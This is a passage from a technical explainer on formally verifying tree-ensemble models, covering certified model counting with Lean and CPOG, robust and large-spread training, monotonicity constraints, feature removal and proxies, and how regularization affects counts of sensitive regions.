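The checker can contain errors too. Fichte and Szeider tested the two checkers that come with CPOG, one formally verified and one not. The unverified checker reported a wrong count for 7 of 91 certificates. One wrong count had 19 digits and differed from the true count only in the last six, so the error was easy to miss by eye. The checker mishandled fractions, which Fichte and Szeider fixed by changing one line. The verified checker gave the right count every time, although its correctness proof relied on two unproved statements in a library. Fichte and Szeider supplied direct proofs that removed this dependence.

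The tool count-catcher, published in October 2026, turns a CPOG certificate into a theorem in the proof language Lean, stating that a particular formula has exactly N solutions. It produced such theorems for 96 of 180 formulas from the 2022 model counting competition, and for 104 with a longer time limit. For the 96 formulas, the median times were 3.5 seconds for counting, about 30 seconds for generating the certificate and about 16 seconds for checking it in Lean. The largest certificate was 33.9 GB.

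For tree ensembles, the main obstacle is that count-catcher doesn't support projected or weighted counts, and counting sensitive regions normally requires projection. A related format, SCPOG, covers projection, but its checker verifies only that the circuit matches the formula, not the count computed from it. Ganak, the projected counter in Naik and colleagues' experiments, outputs only the count, without a proof to check.

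With one sensitive feature and d = 1, a team could avoid projection by certifying each ordinary count that exact merging uses, such as 2, 4 and 1 in the two-tree example, where 2 + 4 − 1 = 5. Lean can combine such results. Fichte and Szeider added up 737 certified counts to find the number of Latin squares of order 8 (grids in which every symbol occurs once in each row and column). But each count still needs a formula in conjunctive normal form, the encoding that performed worst when Naik and colleagues tried it on XCount's subproblems. This approach is therefore realistic only for small ensembles.

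### Certificates for approximate counts

*Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting* verifies ApproxMC in two parts, because no log can show that a particular estimate is close to the true count when the run may have been unlucky. A general, machine-checked proof establishes that the algorithm meets its (ε, δ) guarantee if every solver call returns a correct answer. A certificate for each run then shows that the answers were correct. It contains the solutions that remained after the random parity constraints were added and a proof that the solver missed none. The certificate can't show that the random choices were really random, and the error probability δ remains.

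XCount has no such certificate. One would require a proof that every diagram represents its subproblem correctly and a general proof for XCount's sampling method. Meel and colleagues' Lean proof covers the original method with binomial samples, not XCount's version with Poisson samples.

### The translation from model to formula

All these logs and certificates start from a formula, so they can't detect a forgotten base score or a wrong threshold.

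| Evidence | What it establishes | What remains unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| SAT or pseudo-Boolean log | the formula has no solution | whether the formula describes the model |
| CPOG certificate | the number of solutions of the formula | whether the formula describes the model |
| ApproxMC certificate | the solver's answers in one run were correct | the random choices, and whether the formula describes the model |
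| Lean theorem with an encoding lemma | the number of objects that fit a definition | whether the definition matches the software |

The user of count-catcher has to supply the encoding lemma in the last row, which is a proof that the formula's solutions correspond one to one to the objects we want to count. For Latin squares, the formula's definition and the accompanying proofs took 983 lines of Lean. For some graph problems, Fichte and Szeider proved one lemma that works for every graph, so users don't have to write a new proof for each graph.

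A lemma of this kind for tree ensembles would be valuable. It would require defining trees, raw scores and sensitive regions in Lean and proving once that the encoding is correct for every ensemble. Each new model would then be input data and need no new proof of the encoding. The proof would be harder than the published ones because summing leaf values requires many auxiliary variables, and the published formulas contain none.

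Even then, the theorem would apply only to trees as defined in Lean. To cover the deployed model, the definition would have to include 32-bit addition, missing values and the base score, and someone would still have to compare it with the library on real inputs.

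## Changing a model that fails or cannot be verified

If a verification run finds a counterexample, the team has to remove the bad behaviour. If the run times out, the model may still satisfy the property, but the team needs one that a solver can handle. Both cases usually require a new model, which the team has to verify from the start.

### Small repairs

Some failures can be fixed without retraining. The two-tree example violates the requirement that every input with x below 3 is positive, because the score is −1 when y is 4 or more. Lowering the cut-off to a probability of 0.25 fixes this, but also makes two regions with x from 3 to below 5 positive. Raising the −2 leaf of Tree 2 to −1 also fixes it, by raising the score to 0, and doesn't change the class of any other region. In a model with a hundred trees, one leaf contributes to very many regions, so an edit like this can easily cause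 a violation elsewhere. Changing the cut-off doesn't fix sensitivity under the gap definition, because the scores stay the same.

Devos and colleagues suggest adding counterexamples to the training set. Each counterexample corrects the data at one point, but does not guarantee that the new model behaves correctly around it. For example, VoTE found violations in Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani's aircraft models, although the models' training data contained none.

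### Training against the worst case

Worst-case training chooses the split that best separates the training records after an attacker has moved each one by up to a distance r, whereas an ordinary training algorithm uses the records as they are.

Suppose a node has ten records and two candidate splits. The first puts all ten on the correct side, but four lie within r of the threshold, so an attacker can push those four across and leave only six correct. The second gets nine right, and no record lies within r of its threshold. Ordinary training picks the first split, while worst-case training picks the second because it accepts one more error without an attack to raise the worst case from six correct records to nine.

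Chen, Zhang, Boning and Hsieh developed this idea in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2019). If 20 records lie near a threshold, an attacker can distribute them over the two sides in 2^20 ways. For boosted trees, the method approximates the worst case by comparing only four of these: all the records stay where they are, all go left, all go right, or all switch sides. *Treant* (2020), by Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, defines the attacker by a list of possible changes, each with a cost, and a total budget, instead of by a distance. It also passes constraints from each split to the later ones, so that growing the tree doesn't create a better attack on a record than those it has already considered.

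Both methods build trees greedily, so the worst case at one split may not be the worst case for the whole ensemble. For trees of depth 1, Andriushchenko and Hein avoid this by using their exact robustness check to compute the worst-case loss of the whole ensemble, then choosing the next tree to reduce it. For deeper trees, they minimise an upper bound on this loss.

Worst-case training makes violations rarer but does not prove that none remain, since it considers only the neighbourhoods of training records. In Ahmad and colleagues' tests, for example, the robustly trained breast cancer model was less sensitive than the ordinary one but still sensitive. Worst-case training also does not make verification easier in theory, except where it restricts the trees to depth 1. It slows down training because it adds work at every split, a problem that *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision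 Trees* addresses.

### Keeping the thresholds of different trees apart

A restriction on the thresholds can make robustness easy to verify without limiting the depth of the trees. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023), in *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, call an ensemble large-spread for a maximum change k if

|v − v′| > 2k

for any thresholds v and v′ that two different trees use on the same feature. Thresholds within one tree may be as close as they like.

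An attacker who can change a feature by up to k can move it within an interval of width 2k. In a large-spread ensemble, this interval never contains thresholds from two different trees, so each feature can affect at most one tree. Attacks on different trees therefore use different features and cannot interfere with each other, so a verifier can find the worst leaf in each tree separately and add up the results.

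The two-tree example is large-spread for any k below 1, since the thresholds in Tree 1 and Tree 2 are 3 and 5 on x, and 2 and 4 on y, respectively. The input x = 3.5, y = 4.5 has a score of −4. Within a distance of k = 0.9 from this input, each tree can output at most +1, which Tree 1 does when x falls below 3 and Tree 2 does when y falls below 4. The attacker can make both changes at once, so the bound of 1 + 1 = 2 is the true maximum score.

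The simple method of adding up worst leaves gave loose certificates in the three-tree example because Trees 2 and 3 share the threshold 5 on x and so can't reach their highest leaves on the same input. The 3-SAT proof of hardness depends on the same kind of conflict, because the trees for different clauses test the same variable at the same threshold. Spacing rules out shared thresholds, which removes the difficulty.

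With the maximum norm, the check takes time linear in the number of nodes. With other norms, attacks on different trees share one limit on the total perturbation, so it matters which trees need the smallest perturbations. If the trees vote, every tree counts equally. For 101 trees, a verifier computes the smallest perturbation that makes each tree vote wrongly, sorts these by size and checks whether the 51 smallest, enough for a majority, together stay within the limit.

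Boosted trees are harder to verify, because one attack may use little of the attacker's budget but barely change the score, while another uses much of the budget and changes the score a lot. Choosing the best combination is a knapsack problem, and *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* proves that verification is NP-hard even with the spacing. Its algorithm uses dynamic programming over the attacker's budget. To get whole numbers, it can round the budget up and the amount each attack uses down, which may cause false alarms but can't miss an attack.

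### How to train a large-spread ensemble

Calzavara and colleagues first tried to select suitable trees from an ordinary random forest. This failed because any two trees already violated the condition: the most useful features appeared in many trees, often with the same thresholds. Their algorithm therefore also moves thresholds:

1. Train a forest with several times as many trees as needed, and start the new ensemble with one of them at random.
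2. Find the remaining tree with the fewest features in conflict with the new ensemble.
3. Push each pair of conflicting thresholds apart by a random amount, and repeat until no conflicts remain or a limit on the number of rounds is reached.
4. Keep the tree if no conflicts remain and discard it otherwise. Return to step 2 until the ensemble is large enough.

For larger ensembles, the training method divides the features into groups and trains a separate set of trees on each group, since trees that share no features can't have conflicting thresholds. The boosted version needs no such repairs because it extends LightGBM so that once a tree has used a threshold, later trees can't use one within 2k of it on the same feature.

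Calzavara and colleagues compared ordinary and large-spread forests that classify by vote. The table shows their results for forests of 101 trees with depth at most 6, under the largest change they tested on each data set. Robustness is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every permitted change. The table gives a range where the verifier Silva ran out of time on some inputs.

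| Data set | k | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, large-spread | Robustness, ordinary | Robustness, large-spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing images | 0.015 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.50–0.52 | 0.89 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.015 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.62–0.72 | 0.94 |
| Malware | 0.015 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Web spam | 0.0006 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

Calzavara and colleagues call the loss of accuracy acceptable, and in most of their tests it was at most 3 percentage points. But in the table, accuracy fell by 9 and 10 points on the two security data sets, where an attacker is most likely. On web spam, the large-spread forests were barely more robust than the ordinary ones, and they relied less on some of the features that mattered most to the ordinary ones.

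Verification was much faster for the large-spread forest. On the digit data, Silva took 14,448 seconds and 64 GB of memory to check the ordinary forest and left 190 test images undecided. Calzavara and colleagues' tool CARVE checked the large-spread forest in 129 seconds with 0.03 GB and decided every image. Giving Silva ten minutes per image only reduced the number undecided to 166.

The boosted version lost less accuracy. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* reports the same accuracy as ordinary boosted models on clothing, digits and web spam for the maximum norm, and a loss of at most 3 points for other norms. This is probably because each boosted tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, including those caused by the spacing. On 500 web spam inputs with k = 0.0008, verification took 4 seconds, compared with 2,142 seconds for an ordinary ensemble of the same size. On digits, Silva was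 at least as fast, so the gain depends on how hard the ordinary model is to verify.

### What the spacing doesn't cover

The method suits small input changes and data sets with many features. If features run from 0 to 1 and k is 0.015, thresholds in different trees must be more than 0.03 apart, so at most 34 trees can use the same feature. For k = 0.1, the limit is five, so a data set with ten features allows at most 50 trees, even if each tree uses only one feature. The data sets in both studies have at least 254 features, so the results provide little evidence about how the method would work for a credit model with 15.

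The spacing also does little to make sensitivity easier to verify, because a sensitive feature can move across its whole range and cross the thresholds of many trees. In the reduction from subset sum, each tree tests a different feature, so the ensemble is large-spread for every k, yet deciding whether one feature can change the class is still NP-hard.

A program can count sensitive regions under the gap definition in polynomial time if there is one sensitive feature, d = 1, and no two trees share a threshold. Each comparison then crosses a single threshold, so only one tree can change its output, and the program can count the regions by comparing that tree's leaves. Neither the experiments on large-spread ensembles nor those with XCount test this combination, although it would avoid XCount's main difficulty, the growth of its diagrams.

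### Monotonicity constraints

XGBoost can force the score never to fall, or never to rise, as a chosen feature increases. Suppose the score must not fall as x increases, and a split on x gives the values 1 on the left and 3 on the right. XGBoost accepts this split because the values are in the right order. It then keeps all later leaf values on the left at or below the midpoint, 2, and all those on the right at or above it. Every tree is therefore monotone in x, and so is their sum, so no solver is needed to establish the property.

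Monotonicity can also make other properties easier to check. If the score never rises as any feature increases, its highest value in a box is at the corner where every feature is lowest. Running the model once at that corner then shows whether a negative input is locally robust. The two-tree example meets this condition except that, for x of 5 or more, the score rises from −5 to −4 as y reaches 4. Changing the −3 leaf to −2 removes the exception without changing any class. For the input x = 4.5, y = 5 and a distance of 1.5, the corner is x = 3, y = 3.5, where the score is −1, so the class can't change.

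If a model is monotone in a feature and that feature can move any distance, a verifier can check sensitivity to that feature alone by comparing only its lowest and highest bands. A feature with 21 bands then needs one comparison instead of 210. The problem remains NP-hard, because that comparison still covers all values of the other features and the subset-sum ensemble is monotone in every feature.

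A monotone model can still be very sensitive to a feature, as the two-tree example is to x, because the monotonicity constraint controls only the direction of that feature's effect.

How much a monotonicity constraint reduces accuracy depends on how risk actually varies with the feature. The constraint mainly removes noise if risk rises with the feature, but it makes a correct model impossible if risk rises and then falls. A monotone model has no glitches, but Chandra and colleagues leave open how to train a glitch-free model without the constraint. For features where monotonicity would be wrong, a team can instead search the trained model for glitches. Chandra and colleagues report that their tool Vikriti usually finishes this search within about an hour and a half for ensembles of up to 1,000 trees of depth 8.

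### Removing the sensitive feature

Removing a feature guarantees that the model is insensitive to it, which makes removal attractive when a solver times out checking that feature. But if other features carry the same information and improve accuracy, training will use them.

The 100 training records from the discussion of realistic counterexamples show that this can undo the removal completely. In those records, x is at least 3 exactly when y is at least 2 and below 4. A new model that ignores x and accepts an input only if y is below 2 makes the same decision as the two-tree example on all 100 records. Both accept 10 of the 70 records with x below 3 and none of the other 30, so the difference between the groups is unchanged.

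The removal still affects decisions on inputs outside the data. For x = 2, y = 3, changing x to 4 flips the old model's decision but not the new one's. The removal therefore guarantees that two people who differ only in x get the same decision, but not that groups with different values of x get similar outcomes.

A team can look for proxies for the removed feature by training a second model to predict it from the remaining features. If the second model succeeds, the remaining features carry much of the same information. In Devos and colleagues' version of the fairness question, the two inputs may differ in a protected attribute or in a proxy for it. But a proxy may also have a legitimate use. For example, a lender has good reason to consider income, even though it may partly predict gender.

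Another option is to train with x and then give the model the same value of x for everyone. Including x in training makes the model less likely to use other features as proxies for it. The fixed value still affects the model's decisions. The two-tree example accepts every input with y below 4 when x is fixed at 1, but rejects every input when x is fixed at 4.

### Smaller ensembles

When the solver runs out of time, the most direct change is to use fewer or shallower trees. In Calzavara and colleagues' ordinary forests, going from 101 trees of depth 6 to 25 trees of depth 4 lowered accuracy from 0.99 to 0.97 on digits, from 0.96 to 0.93 on clothing, from 0.94 to 0.90 on web spam and from 0.98 to 0.88 on malware. With a limit of one second per input, Silva computed exact robustness figures for all the small forests, but only ranges for some of the large ones.

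Smaller forests were not reliably more robust. At the largest change, the small forest was more robust on clothing (0.60 versus about 0.51) and malware (0.83 versus 0.78), but less robust on web spam (0.78 versus 0.81).

Among large-spread ensembles, a smaller one can also be the better choice, because fewer trees have to share the available thresholds. On web spam with k = 0.0006, a large-spread ensemble of 25 trees had an accuracy of 0.89 and a robustness of 0.85, while one of 101 trees had an accuracy of 0.85 and a robustness of 0.82 and took longer to verify.

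XCount often fails on models with more than 400 thresholds, so for counting, depth matters more than the number of trees. A tree of depth 3 has at most seven thresholds, so 57 such trees stay below 400, but seven full trees of depth 6 can exceed 400. A team can also limit the thresholds directly by having XGBoost or LightGBM group each feature's values into a fixed number of bins. With 16 bins, a feature has at most 15 thresholds, however many trees use it.

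### Regularization and the number of sensitive regions

Regularization adds a penalty for complexity to the training objective, which usually makes trees smaller as well. In XGBoost, the penalty for a tree with T leaves and leaf values w₁ to w_T is

γT + α(|w₁| + … + |w_T|) + (λ/2)(w₁² + … + w_T²).

Naik and colleagues expected a stronger L1 penalty, set by the parameter α, to reduce overfitting and therefore sensitivity, and used XCount to test this on the Adult census data. They trained 24 models, with 20, 30 or 40 trees of depth 3 or 4 and α set to 0, 1, 5 or 10. For each of 13 features, they divided the number of sensitive regions at each α by the number without the penalty. They left out cases where the model didn't use the feature or had no sensitive regions to begin with.

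The number of sensitive regions fell as the penalty rose, while the models' predictions remained about equally good. For 40 trees of depth 3, accuracy was 0.859 without the penalty and 0.858 at α = 10. Accuracy alone is weak evidence because, judging by the published precision and recall, only about 16% of the test records are positive, so a model that always predicted "negative" would reach 84%. But recall also stayed at 0.218, as did the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well the scores rank positive records above negative ones, at 0.867.

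Naik and colleagues pooled the thresholds of the four models in each comparison, because otherwise a model with fewer thresholds would have fewer regions to count. For example, the two-tree model has eight sensitive regions with the redundant threshold at y = 1 described earlier and five without it, although its scores are the same. If regularization removed that threshold, the count would fall by 38%. With pooled thresholds, both versions have 12 regions, eight of them sensitive, so the ratio of their sensitive-region counts is correctly 1.

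A second source of distortion remains after pooling, because the L1 penalty shrinks the leaf values while the study kept the gap at G = 0.5 for every α. XGBoost computes a leaf value from the sum of the loss gradients of the records in the leaf, and the penalty moves this sum towards zero by α. At α = 10, the value of a leaf with a sum of 1,000 shrinks by 1%, one with a sum of 20 shrinks by half, and one with a sum below 10 becomes zero. Some differences between scores will therefore drop below 0.5 even if the trees keep the same splits. This may be a real improvement, if the shrunken leaves had fitted noise, or only a change of scale, like dividing every leaf value by 10.

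The study covers one data set and small models, and its comparisons are not independent because the same 24 models supply the results for all 13 features. It supports using region counts to compare versions of a model, which was its purpose, but doesn't establish that regularization reduces sensitivity in general. The ratios also can't show whether any model meets a fixed limit, because half of a very large count may still exceed it. A further study could separate a real improvement from a change of scale by counting the regions where changing the feature flips the class, since shrinking all scores by the same factor doesn't change that count.
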